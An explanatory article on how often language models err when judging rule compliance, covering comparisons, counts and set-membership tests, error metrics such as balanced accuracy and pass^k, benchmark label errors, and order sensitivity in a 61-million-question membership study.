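# How reliably language models check rules: error rates on comparison, counting and set membership

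## What does a model do when it checks whether a rule was followed?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers fit its parameters, usually billions of numbers, to a very large collection of writing. The model can then compute how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Companies and researchers now use such models to check compliance by giving the model a written rule along with a text, a record or a log of actions, and asking whether the rule was followed.

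Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. The text a user supplies is the prompt. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, and the correct answer is "no". Greedy decoding is then wrong every time, and sampling is wrong nine times in ten. Asking again and taking a majority vote does not help much here. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) observed in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that voting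 averages out the noise of sampling but leaves consistent errors in place.

Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. They generate these steps as tokens, the same way they generate the answer.

A model that checks whether a rule was followed is called a judge, and its final answer on one rule and one case ("complies" or "does not comply") is the verdict. When there are many requirements, people list them in a rubric, and the judge answers yes or no for each item. To find out whether the judge is right, people compare its answers with the ground truth, an answer that counts as correct because a program computed it or human annotators settled on it. A "yes" where the ground truth is "no" is a false positive, and the reverse is a false negative.

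### An expense claim

Suppose a company's rule is that an expense claim qualifies if the amount is at most 75 euros, the category is meals, travel, lodging or books, and the employee has filed no more than three claims that week, including this one. An employee files a claim for 68.50 euros under "travel".

Checking it takes a comparison (is 68.50 at most 75?), a membership test (is "travel" on the list?) and a count (how many entries in the log carry her name and this week's date, and is that number at most three?). The word "and" joins them, so all three have to come out true. In the programming language Python the whole check looks like this:

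```python
ALLOWED = {"meals", "travel", "lodging", "books"}

def complies(claim, log):      # log includes the present claim
    amount_ok   = claim.amount <= 75
    category_ok = claim.category in ALLOWED
    this_week   = [c for c in log
                   if c.employee == claim.employee
                   and c.week == claim.week]
    count_ok    = len(this_week) <= 3
    return amount_ok and category_ok and count_ok
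```

Suppose the log holds four of her claims for that week. The amount and category pass, but the count fails, so the function returns "False". A judge that miscounts the four entries as three will approve a claim that the company should refuse, even if it handles everything else correctly. If the amount were 90 euros, the same miscount would not change the verdict, because the amount alone would be enough to refuse the claim. So a correct verdict does not prove that every step behind it was correct, and the error rate on steps can differ from the error rate on verdicts.

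Comparisons, counts and membership tests like these are elementary steps because each has a single correct answer that a short program could compute. Deciding whether a taxi ride counts as travel is not an elementary step, since reasonable people might disagree.

Code alone should check a claim when the data sit in tidy fields and a few lines can settle it. But real rules tend to mix such claims with ones that code can't easily settle, as when the taxi question and the 75 euros appear in the same paragraph. In the benchmark in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), code checks the rules about formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, checks the semantic rules and the business or legal ones. Code also has nothing to inspect when a rule concerns conduct that leaves no mark in the output. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read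 each file individually. In practice, a language model judge therefore often gets the whole mixed rule, including the elementary steps.

### Obeying, applying, judging

Research on models and rules covers three different tasks, and a score on one of them is easily taken for a score on another.

Obeying means producing text under a rule. In the expense example, an assistant model drafts the employee's claims and has to keep them within the limits. The best-known test is IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, all of which code can check. *The Compliance Gap* gives the example of "fewer than 400 words", which a word counter can check. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tests exact word counts the same way. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) puts several rules in one prompt, for instance by asking for an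 essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", keeps every word to eight characters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The response passes only if it follows every rule. In all these tests, a program checks what the model writes. A bad score shows that the model failed to follow the rules while writing, but it doesn't show whether the model could count the words in someone else's paragraph.

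Applying a rule means using it to reach a result. For example, if an employee files three meal claims in a week, for 40, 62 and 90 euros, the company owes her 102 euros, because the last claim is over the limit. In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from following instructions. An instruction tells the model directly what to do, whereas a rule has the form "if ... then ...", so the model must first establish whether the condition holds. One part of their benchmark consists of Chinese criminal cases, in which the model has to name the charge using the relevant article of law. They sort failures into triggering errors, where the model picks an irrelevant rule, such as the limit for contractors, and execution errors, where it picks the right rule but gets the result wrong, for instance by including the 90 euros in the total.

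Judging means deciding whether a finished output or record complies. *TOD-ProcBench* (2025), a benchmark of customer-service style dialogues with written procedures, tests judging and obeying separately. In one task the model assesses whether a reply follows the instruction, and in another it continues the conversation itself. All the models judged worse when they first had to generate the relevant instruction from the conversation, which suggests that finding the rule is a separate difficulty. In the writing task, another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assessed the replies, so its mistakes as a judge affect the scores for obeying.

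Most published error rates for single comparisons, counts and membership tests come from a simplified form of applying, in which the prompt states two numbers or a list, the model answers, and a program compares the answer with the correct one. These tests are relevant to judging because a judge needs the same steps, though it usually has to find the numbers in a longer record first, which probably makes the task harder. Direct evidence on judging comes from benchmarks in which the correct verdict is already known. Scores for obeying are plentiful, but they are the weakest guide to how well a model checks rules.

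### Where judges already work

Rubric grading is the most visible use. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, on 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that pairs each question with a rubric written by physicians. One item awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. There were 41,180 items to grade and the study's coders had no clinical training, so GPT-4.1 did the grading. The main result, that the overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, therefore depends on GPT-4.1's verdicts. If it wrongly decides that an overview did what an item describes, the overview gains 7 points on the antibiotics item or loses 8 on the warfarin item.

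GPT-4.1 was a defensible choice of judge, since in a sample of 3,000 items it agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681 on macro-F1, a score that weights met and unmet items equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement). But agreement among physicians is a weak standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that they disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, so some of the judge's apparent errors are really disputes about medicine. An elementary step, such as checking whether 68.50 is below 75, has only one correct answer, so an error there can't be a dispute of this kind.

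Verdicts matter more in training, because they change the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a checker scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), technical reports suggest that the makers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all build rubric-like criteria into their training or data pipelines, though the documentation is often partial. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to turn a verdict into a number. A judge marks each rubric item as satisfied or not and identifies the reasoning step concerned. Items that describe known mistakes share a total of minus 1, so if there are four, each "yes" subtracts a quarter of a point. The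 algorithm adds up the points for each step, rescales them against the other responses to the same prompt, and applies the result to every token of that step.

What judge errors do to such a scheme is partly a matter of arithmetic, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, lay out in a survey of 58 studies. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, and let r\* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. If errors depend on nothing except r\*, the expected reward is

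ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r\*

A correct response therefore receives J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ more reward on average than an incorrect one, and the algorithm learns only from that difference. When J is zero there is no signal, and when J is negative training favors incorrect responses. The survey cites a model-based judge that Cai and colleagues tested on competition mathematics. Its false positive rate was 33.6% and its false negative rate was 16.2%, so J was about 0.50, half the signal of a perfect checker.

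Two judges with the same J can do different amounts of harm, because false positives do more damage than false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains that a false positive rewards a failed attempt and so reinforces the wrong behaviour, while a false negative mainly slows learning. *MetaRubric* (2026) documents one such false positive, in which judges give high scores to empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is entirely missing. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which judges at or below 81% accuracy left the trained model worse than it was at the start, while judges at or above 92% improved it. Their survey treats accuracy as only a coarse predictor, however.

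Policy checks are the use most similar to the expense claim. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that take a written policy and a text and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. For example, a video game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and have the model classify posts under it. OpenAI runs a related internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which helps block unsafe images and videos during generation. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. In a policy check, a false negative (the judge fails to match a harmful text to the policy) lets the text through, and a false positive blocks a harmless one.

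The published accuracy of these tools is low, in good part because the scoring is all-or-nothing. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies in the prompt at once, where a text counts as correctly labelled only if the label is right under every policy. Safety Reasoner labelled 52.2% of texts correctly, the two downloadable models 46.3% and 43.6%, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. With five policies per text and independent errors, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% on each policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

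### Why a trivial step can fail

The Python function must visit every entry in the log to produce the number it returns. A language model given the same log computes probabilities for the next token, and that computation need not be a count. The model may give "three" the highest probability because it did in effect tally the entries, or because "three" is a likely word after a rule that mentions three claims. The review *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to training, which optimises next-token prediction but does not directly optimise the validity of a whole derivation.

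This is why difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models. Models from Google and OpenAI have won medals at international mathematics competitions. But in *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, even for reasoning models, and most of the models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

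In most of their errors, the models either shifted one number a few places against the other or got a carry wrong in a column where the digits sum to 9 or 10. These two mistakes account for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. Tokenization probably explains part of the shifting. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, and the model did better on numbers whose length is a multiple of three. A model asked for just the answer also has to write the leftmost digit first, which is awkward because carrying works from right to left.

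The experiment shows that a model that is good at hard mathematics still needs to be tested on the simple step. It does not prove that a model will get 68.50 against 75 wrong, because the sums that caused trouble were far longer than anything on an expense claim, and newer models have come out since. Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code did far better than the other systems, usually by writing a short Python script to do the addition. It still made some errors when it did not call the tool or when it copied the script's answer incorrectly.

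## How is the error rate on a simple step measured?

For addition and counting, a single percentage is enough because each answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the ground truth, and the error rate is the share that don't. But a yes-or-no step can produce two kinds of error, a false yes or a false no, and so can a verdict. A test set may contain very few cases where one of these errors is possible.

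### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Suppose a test set contains 100 expense claims, of which 95 comply with the rule and 5 don't. A judge that answers "complies" every time, without reading the claims, is 95% accurate.

The separate error rates expose it:

- false positive rate = false positives ÷ all cases where the correct answer is "no"
- false negative rate = false negatives ÷ all cases where the correct answer is "yes"

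This judge approves all 5 of the bad claims, so its false positive rate is 100%. Its false negative rate is zero. Balanced accuracy combines the two by averaging the accuracy on true "yes" cases and the accuracy on true "no" cases:

balanced accuracy = ½ · [(1 − false negative rate) + (1 − false positive rate)]

The always-yes judge has a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, which is what coin flips would get on average. Another judge might read the claims, approve 85 of the 95 good ones and refuse 4 of the 5 bad ones. Its accuracy is 89%, six points below the always-yes judge's, but its balanced accuracy is 84.7%.

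Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report a similar reversal between two judges at Meta. The judges had to spot policy violations, so a "yes" means "violation", and 83 of the 1,000 test cases were violations. The first judge caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms. The second caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

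They prefer balanced accuracy because of what people usually do with judges, which is to compare models. If a share x of a model's outputs are violations, the judge will report a share

y = (true positive rate) · x + (false positive rate) · (1 − x)

where the true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate. Take two models whose true shares differ by 10 points. The judge will show a difference of 10 points multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. That factor is the J from the arithmetic of training rewards, and balanced accuracy is just (J + 1) / 2. The eager judge has a J of 0.61 and would show the gap as 6.1 points, and the cautious one would show it as 4.9. In 100,000 simulated scenarios, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy found the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy.

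Balanced accuracy gives both error rates the same weight, but a company may care more about one of them, so balanced accuracy alone can't determine which judge it should use on real cases. More than two thirds of the eager judge's alarms were false, which takes a lot of work if a person has to look into every one. Anyone who publishes a single figure for a judge should therefore publish both error rates too.

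### Asking the same question again

One run per question doesn't reveal whether the model would get the same question right tomorrow. Suppose a model answers a particular question correctly with probability p, independently on each attempt. Researchers then use two measures:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct
- pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k attempts are correct

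Programmers like pass@k because they can run tests on several candidate programs and keep one that works. A company checking expense claims has no such test for picking out the correct verdict. If it had one, it wouldn't need the judge. Pass^k is therefore more relevant to the company.

The measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline while following the company's written policy. A program checks whether the agent left the database in the correct final state and gave the customer the required information. On the shop tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task, was about 25%.

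Since p is unknown, it has to come from data. Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count the c correct runs, and estimate

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run was correct. The benchmark score is the average of these fractions over all tasks. For example, if a model gets a question right in 6 of 8 runs, then C(6, 4) = 15 and C(8, 4) = 70, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21.4%. The matching estimate of pass@4, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), is 100%, because only two runs failed and any group of four must contain a success.

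Skipping the combinatorics and computing (6/8)^4 gives 31.6%, but this shortcut gives too high an estimate on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The observed share of correct runs fluctuates around p, and because the curve p^k bends upward, a share above p raises the result by more than a share equally far below p lowers it.

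Under greedy decoding, where repeated runs should agree, pass^k and pass@k both collapse into plain accuracy.

### When errors cluster

Suppose a model always answers 90% of the questions in a test correctly and gets each of the other 10% right half the time. Its accuracy on a single run is 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 95%. For four runs,

pass^4 = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.5^4 = 90.6%

Fewer than one question in ten goes wrong at least once in four runs. Raising the 95% average to the fourth power gives 0.95^4 = 81.5%, which wrongly implies that nearly one in five would. Milletarì and Kundu instead compute the measure for each task and then average the results.

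Models with identical accuracy can behave very differently on repetition:

| Where the errors fall | Accuracy | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question fails 5% of the time | 95% | 81.5% | over 99.9% |
| 90% of questions never fail, 10% fail half the time | 95% | 90.6% | 99.4% |
| 95% of questions never fail, 5% always fail | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Measured errors cluster on particular tasks, at least when the tasks are longer. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks in τ-bench was 25%, but it would have been about 2% if the model had had the same 61% chance of passing every task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a Claude Sonnet model passed 19.3% of individual runs on 87 tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once, and 12 of those (13.8% of all the tasks) on all five runs. Five independent successes at a 19.3% pass rate would happen about 3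 times in 10,000. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents three attempts at each multi-stage analysis. On one group of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, meaning that all three attempts at any given task had the same result.

Majority votes help so little because errors cluster on the same questions. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had the same judge vote several times on which of two responses was better. They measured the correlation between its errors on a scale from 0 (independent votes) to 1 (the votes on a question are all right or all wrong). For judges from the Qwen3 family, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 on LLMBar, one of the test sets. Predictions of the majority's accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes, and by 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation.

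However, clustered errors are easier to deal with once someone knows where they are. If a judge fails only on claims in foreign currencies, the company can send those claims to a person or a program. The average error rate doesn't help locate the errors, and it may not match the rate any company sees, since a company with no claims in foreign currencies would see no errors.

Clustering also limits what repetition can teach. Let M be the number of questions, N the number of runs on each, v the variance of p across questions, and q the average of p(1 − p), which captures the randomness of single runs. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the measured accuracy, treating the questions as a random sample from a larger population:

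variance = v / M + q / (N · M)

More runs shrink only the term with q. The v / M term remains even with unlimited runs, because the test still contains only M questions. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, making the estimate look about three times as precise as it was.

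### Changing the question but not the answer

Repeating a question word for word tests only the randomness of the model's sampling. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the answer changes. For example, reordering the list of allowed categories doesn't change whether "travel" is on it. Renaming the employee doesn't change how many claims she filed, and "at most 75 euros" means the same as "no more than 75 euros". The tester has to choose rewordings carefully, since "under 75 euros" looks equivalent but gives a different answer for a claim of exactly 75 euros.

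Asking two versions of the same question can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If a yes-or-no question has one correct answer and the two versions get different answers, exactly one of those answers is wrong. So if the answers differ for a share d of questions, the error rate averaged over both versions is at least d / 2. Yang and colleagues did this by swapping the order of the two responses that a judge had to compare. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in the study, changed its verdict on 14.7% of pairs. Assuming one response in each pair is better, its error rate averaged over both orders was at least 7.35%.

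The real error rate can be far higher than this minimum. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, which implies an error rate of at least 16%, but its error rate measured against the labels was 53.7%. If a judge prefers the wrong response in both orders, an invariance test counts that as a success. The judge that always answers "complies" would pass every invariance test, as would a model that always reads "at most 75" as "below 75". A model can be consistent across runs or wordings and still be wrong every time, so measuring consistency can't replace comparing answers with the ground truth. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, therefore require correct answers across repeated runs and close variants of a question.

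### Zero mistakes is not a zero error rate

A test may also miss rare errors altogether. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in 200 independent comparisons. If its true error rate were e, the chance of this would be (1 − e)^200, which is about 5% when e is 1.5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 200 comparisons without a mistake rule out only error rates above roughly 1.5%.

The general rule comes from setting (1 − e)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for e. For large n the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes about 4.6, so the upper limit on the error rate after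 the same 200 error-free trials would be 2.3%.

At an error rate of 1.5%, a company that checks 100,000 claims a year would get 1,500 wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a mistake. This is practical for simple steps because a program can write both the questions and the answers, and one study of membership tests used about 60 million queries. It is much harder for whole verdicts that a person has to label.

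The rule assumes independent trials, so clustering matters here too. If the 200 clean trials were 20 questions asked ten times each, the tester has seen only 20 questions. The model could always fail on as many as 14% of all such questions, and a sample of 20 would still miss all of them one time in twenty. Test sets with few "no" cases have the same weakness. If a judge rejected all 5 of the bad claims in the set of 100, its false positive rate could still be as high as 45%.

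### When the label is wrong

All these calculations assume that the test's labels are correct. If a label is wrong, a correct answer is counted as an error. Suppose 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are flipped and a model's real error rate is 1%. Its measured error rate will be 0.01 · 0.95 + 0.99 · 0.05 = 5.9%, mostly because of the flipped labels.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked how often fifteen well-known benchmarks contain wrong labels or defective questions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were themselves defective. One question describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the official answer was 2. Another begins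 with ten stalls of cows and ends with twenty.

For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, they examined 300 questions, removed 26 and relabelled one. (Their introduction gives a lower error rate for the benchmark, 5%.) Cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent model errors came from faults in the benchmark. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3.

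Questions written by a program had fewer defects. Two logic benchmarks made this way, with 200 questions each, needed no corrections. But a program can still produce a flawed question when it computes the right answer. In Object Counting, which is closer to the elementary steps of a compliance check, 9 of the 200 questions had to be removed although none had a wrong label, and benchmark defects accounted for 24% of the models' errors.

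The errors that remain after the cleaning are real mistakes by the models. On the 191 remaining counting questions, Mistral Small made 18 mistakes, GPT-4o mini made 14, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o made 4. OpenAI's o1 made none, but by the rule of three its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. All of these models are old by now, so the figures are better evidence about benchmarks than about current systems.

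Some of the surviving errors also cluster in particular kinds of problem. A June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. When the researchers wrote similar problems whose answer was a prime number, the model made this mistake 20% of the time. The mistake would barely change the error rate on a benchmark with few such problems.

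When cleaning the data, Vendrow and colleagues looked only at questions where some model disagreed with the label, so, as they point out, their count of bad questions is a minimum. If every model repeats a wrong label, the question stays in and counts as a success for all of them, so the cleaned error rates may be slightly too low.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for bad labels using a method from school exam design. Stronger models should match the label on a sound question more often than weaker ones, so if they match it less often, the label is probably wrong. They applied this method to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, including several that test judges. GPT-5.4, weighing the opinions of several other models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled, so that figure has some error too. Many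 of the faults came from automatic labelling rules, which marked a response as better because it met a formal condition. Others were old mistakes, some from GSM8K, that newer benchmarks had copied.

They also found that one leading reward model (a model that scores responses for use in training) did well on the benchmark partly because of mistakes in the labels. On the questions with suspect labels, it agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark's data in training, or its makers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

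When the correct label is a matter of opinion, even the number of wrong labels is uncertain. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits 8,552 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. The audit flagged 450 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of them as errors. With two more models as arbiters, at least two of the three confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. This problem is mostly absent from elementary steps but often affects whole verdicts, so the rate of agreement between human annotators matters in benchmarks of judges such as RuVerBench.

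### Answers that software can't read

A test program has to extract an answer from the model's text, but sometimes the text contains no usable answer because it breaks off or ends in "it depends". The tester then has to decide how to score it. Suppose a model gets 940 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right and 20 wrong, and gives no usable answer to the other 40. Counting those 40 as errors gives an error rate of 6%. Dropping them gives 20 out of 960, or 2.1%. Some software fills in a default answer, and if the default is right half the time, the error rate is 4%.

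Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they had pairs of judges debate each other. In debates between the small Qwen3-1.7B and the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the opening round and the final verdict. But their software had recorded every unreadable opening answer as a vote for response A and hadn't logged how often that happened, so they concluded that they could not attribute the gain to the debate.

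Leaving out runs with no usable answer is reasonable for some comparisons. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, tested 16 AI systems that audit patient records. To measure how many correct verdicts rested on forbidden shortcuts, they looked only at runs that had produced a report. A hospital choosing a system would also want to know how often it fails to produce one. In a compliance check, how the software records an unreadable answer by default matters most. If it records "complies" and the claim actually breaks the rules, the result is a false positive.

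## How often do models misjudge whether an item belongs to a set?

Checking whether "travel" is on the list of allowed categories is a set membership test. A mathematical set is defined only by its members, so their order and meaning make no difference. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement of how often language models get this step wrong, in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*. They put about 61 million membership questions to seven models, using sets of at most four elements, the length of the list in the expense rule.

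### 61 million questions about 22 short lists

Ten of the 22 sets are complete categories, such as the four suits of playing cards or the four cardinal directions. The researchers used a category only if every model could name whichever element they left out, regardless of the order of the other three. Three more sets contain related words (cherry, pear, melon, banana) and three contain related numbers (100, 200, 300, 400). The remaining six contain words or numbers with nothing obvious in common, such as candy, amethyst, belt and pond.

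There are three kinds of question. Some ask about a true member, such as whether Hearts is among the four suits. Others remove an element and then ask about it, such as whether Diamonds is among Hearts, Clubs and Spades. The third kind asks about an intruder from a different set, such as whether East is among Hearts, Clubs and Spades. The researchers skipped intruders for the six unrelated sets. They asked every question with the list in every possible order, and since four elements have 24 orders and three have 6, this gives

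- 22 · 4 · 24 = 2,112 questions about true members
- 22 · 4 · 6 = 528 questions about removed members
- 16 · 4 · 6 = 384 questions about intruders

or 3,024 in total. The correct answer is "yes" for 70% of them.

Each question went into 2,880 prompt templates, which are fixed wordings with slots for the list and the item. Of these, 960 are in ordinary English, in two classes. One class asks directly whether the set contains the item, and the other first states what the set consists of or adds this as a condition. Within each class, the templates differ slightly in their terms ("set" or "list", and "element", "item", "string" or "character sequence"), in quotation marks (three styles), in list layout (five formats), and in whether the list or the item comes first.

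The other 1,920 templates show the model a short Python program and ask what it will output. For the expense rule, such a program could be:

```python
allowed = {"meals", "travel", "lodging", "books"}
result = "travel" in allowed
```

Half of the Python templates use the operator "in", as here. The other half go through the elements one by one in a loop.

Each of the seven models answered 8,709,120 prompts, which combined 3,024 questions with 2,880 templates. Every prompt began with an instruction to answer in a single word, so the models wrote no intermediate steps. The researchers used greedy decoding. The scoring software looked for "yes" or "true" and for "no" or "false". It scored an answer as wrong if it found both or neither, as it did for about 0.14% of answers.

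### Missed members and false members

The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The last column is calculated from other numbers in the paper, which does not report it directly.

| Model | Accuracy | False "yes" on removed members | False "yes" on intruders | Missed members (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.670% | 5.716% | 4.363% | 5.4% |
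| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.470% | 1.541% | 0.594% | 0.27% |
| Mistral-24B | 98.512% | 0.019% | 0.000% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.892% | 0.134% | 0.004% | 0.12% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 98.832% | 0.587% | 0.191% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.467% | 0.030% | 0.036% | 0.75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.462% | 0.073% | 0.076% | 0.74% |

To derive the false negative rate, let e be a model's overall error rate, m its false positive rate on removed members and i its false positive rate on intruders. Then

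false negative rate = (3,024 · e − 528 · m − 384 · i) / 2,112

Mistral-24B has an overall error rate of 1.488%, or 45.0 errors on an average template. Only 0.1 of these were false positives (0.019% of 528 questions). The other 44.9 were on the 2,112 questions about true members, an error rate of 2.1%. In nearly all of its errors, therefore, Mistral either failed to recognize a member or gave an answer that the software couldn't read.

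Hergert and colleagues don't report how many unreadable answers each model gave. If all of them came from Mistral, they would make up about two thirds of its errors, so the derived rates are best read as upper limits on the true rate of missed members.

Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have almost identical accuracies, but the smaller model wrongly accepted 1.14% of non-members and the larger one 0.03%. Suppose a company receives 100,000 expense claims, 5,000 of them in a forbidden category, and the models make errors at the same rates. The smaller model would approve 57 of the forbidden claims and refuse about 250 good ones. The larger model would approve about two and refuse about 710, so a company that worries about fraud would choose the larger one.

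Missed members outnumber false positives for most of the models, and only Llama-3.1-8B shows the reverse. This is partly because true members make up 70% of the questions. But Mistral, Phi and the two 70B models also have a higher miss rate than false positive rate, and the mix of questions can't be the reason for that.

Hergert and colleagues report about 790,000 errors, but the accuracies in their table average 98.615%, which implies about 844,000. Excluding the roughly 85,000 unreadable answers doesn't reconcile the two figures. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

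### Changing the order of the list

Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered "no" when asked whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contained "East". When the suits were reordered as (Hearts, Spades, Clubs) in the same prompt template, the model incorrectly answered "yes".

To see how common this is, the researchers grouped questions that differed only in the order of the list. This gave 240 distinct questions (88 about true members, 88 about removed members and 64 about intruders), and they checked whether the model answered each one correctly in every order. It failed in at least one order on a few percent of them, with large differences between models and kinds of prompt. That is well above the overall error rates, so many lists that a model usually handles have some order in which it fails. The problem also occurs in the Python prompts, although the order of a set doesn't affect what the program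 prints.

Even so, the errors seem to cluster on certain questions, much as they do when an agent repeats whole tasks. If a model erred independently on 0.5% of prompts, it would get about 11% of the questions with 24 orders wrong in at least one order. The actual share is only a few percent.

Order can matter because a language model processes a list as a sequence of tokens, and the usual design doesn't make the result independent of their order. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) treats order sensitivity as a general weakness of language models that also affects multiple-choice questions and automated evaluation, and proposes a modified model whose output doesn't depend on the order. A company using an ordinary model could always list its categories alphabetically, but that might be one of the orders that lead to more errors.

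### Brackets, quotation marks and word choice

Hergert and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how much each feature of a template contributes to accuracy, averaging its effect over combinations of the other features. For the simpler class of English templates, the most important feature was different for every model they show. The order of the list and the item often mattered, but some models did much better with the list first and others with the item first.

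Accuracy also varied across Python prompts with equivalent programs. It usually fell when the program built its set by splitting a string ("North South West East") into words, though this made little difference for Llama-3.2-3B. Most models also did worse when the program tested membership directly instead of through a separate function, but Qwen did slightly better.

The templates also changed which questions a model got wrong. The researchers compared error rates on all 3,024 questions between classes of template. The patterns were similar for the two Python classes and somewhat similar for English templates that put the list and the item in the same order. Otherwise there was little resemblance, even within a single model. A question that is hard in one wording may therefore be easy in another, so a tester can't assume that the hard questions found with one prompt will cover every other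 prompt.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied a 70B Llama model on tasks such as finding the fruit in a list. They looked at its attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens influence the current one. When the question came after the list, the model used a small group of these heads to pick out the matching item once it had read both. When the question came first, the model mostly marked each item as a match or not while processing the list. These two methods could easily have different weaknesses, which may be why the position of the list matters.

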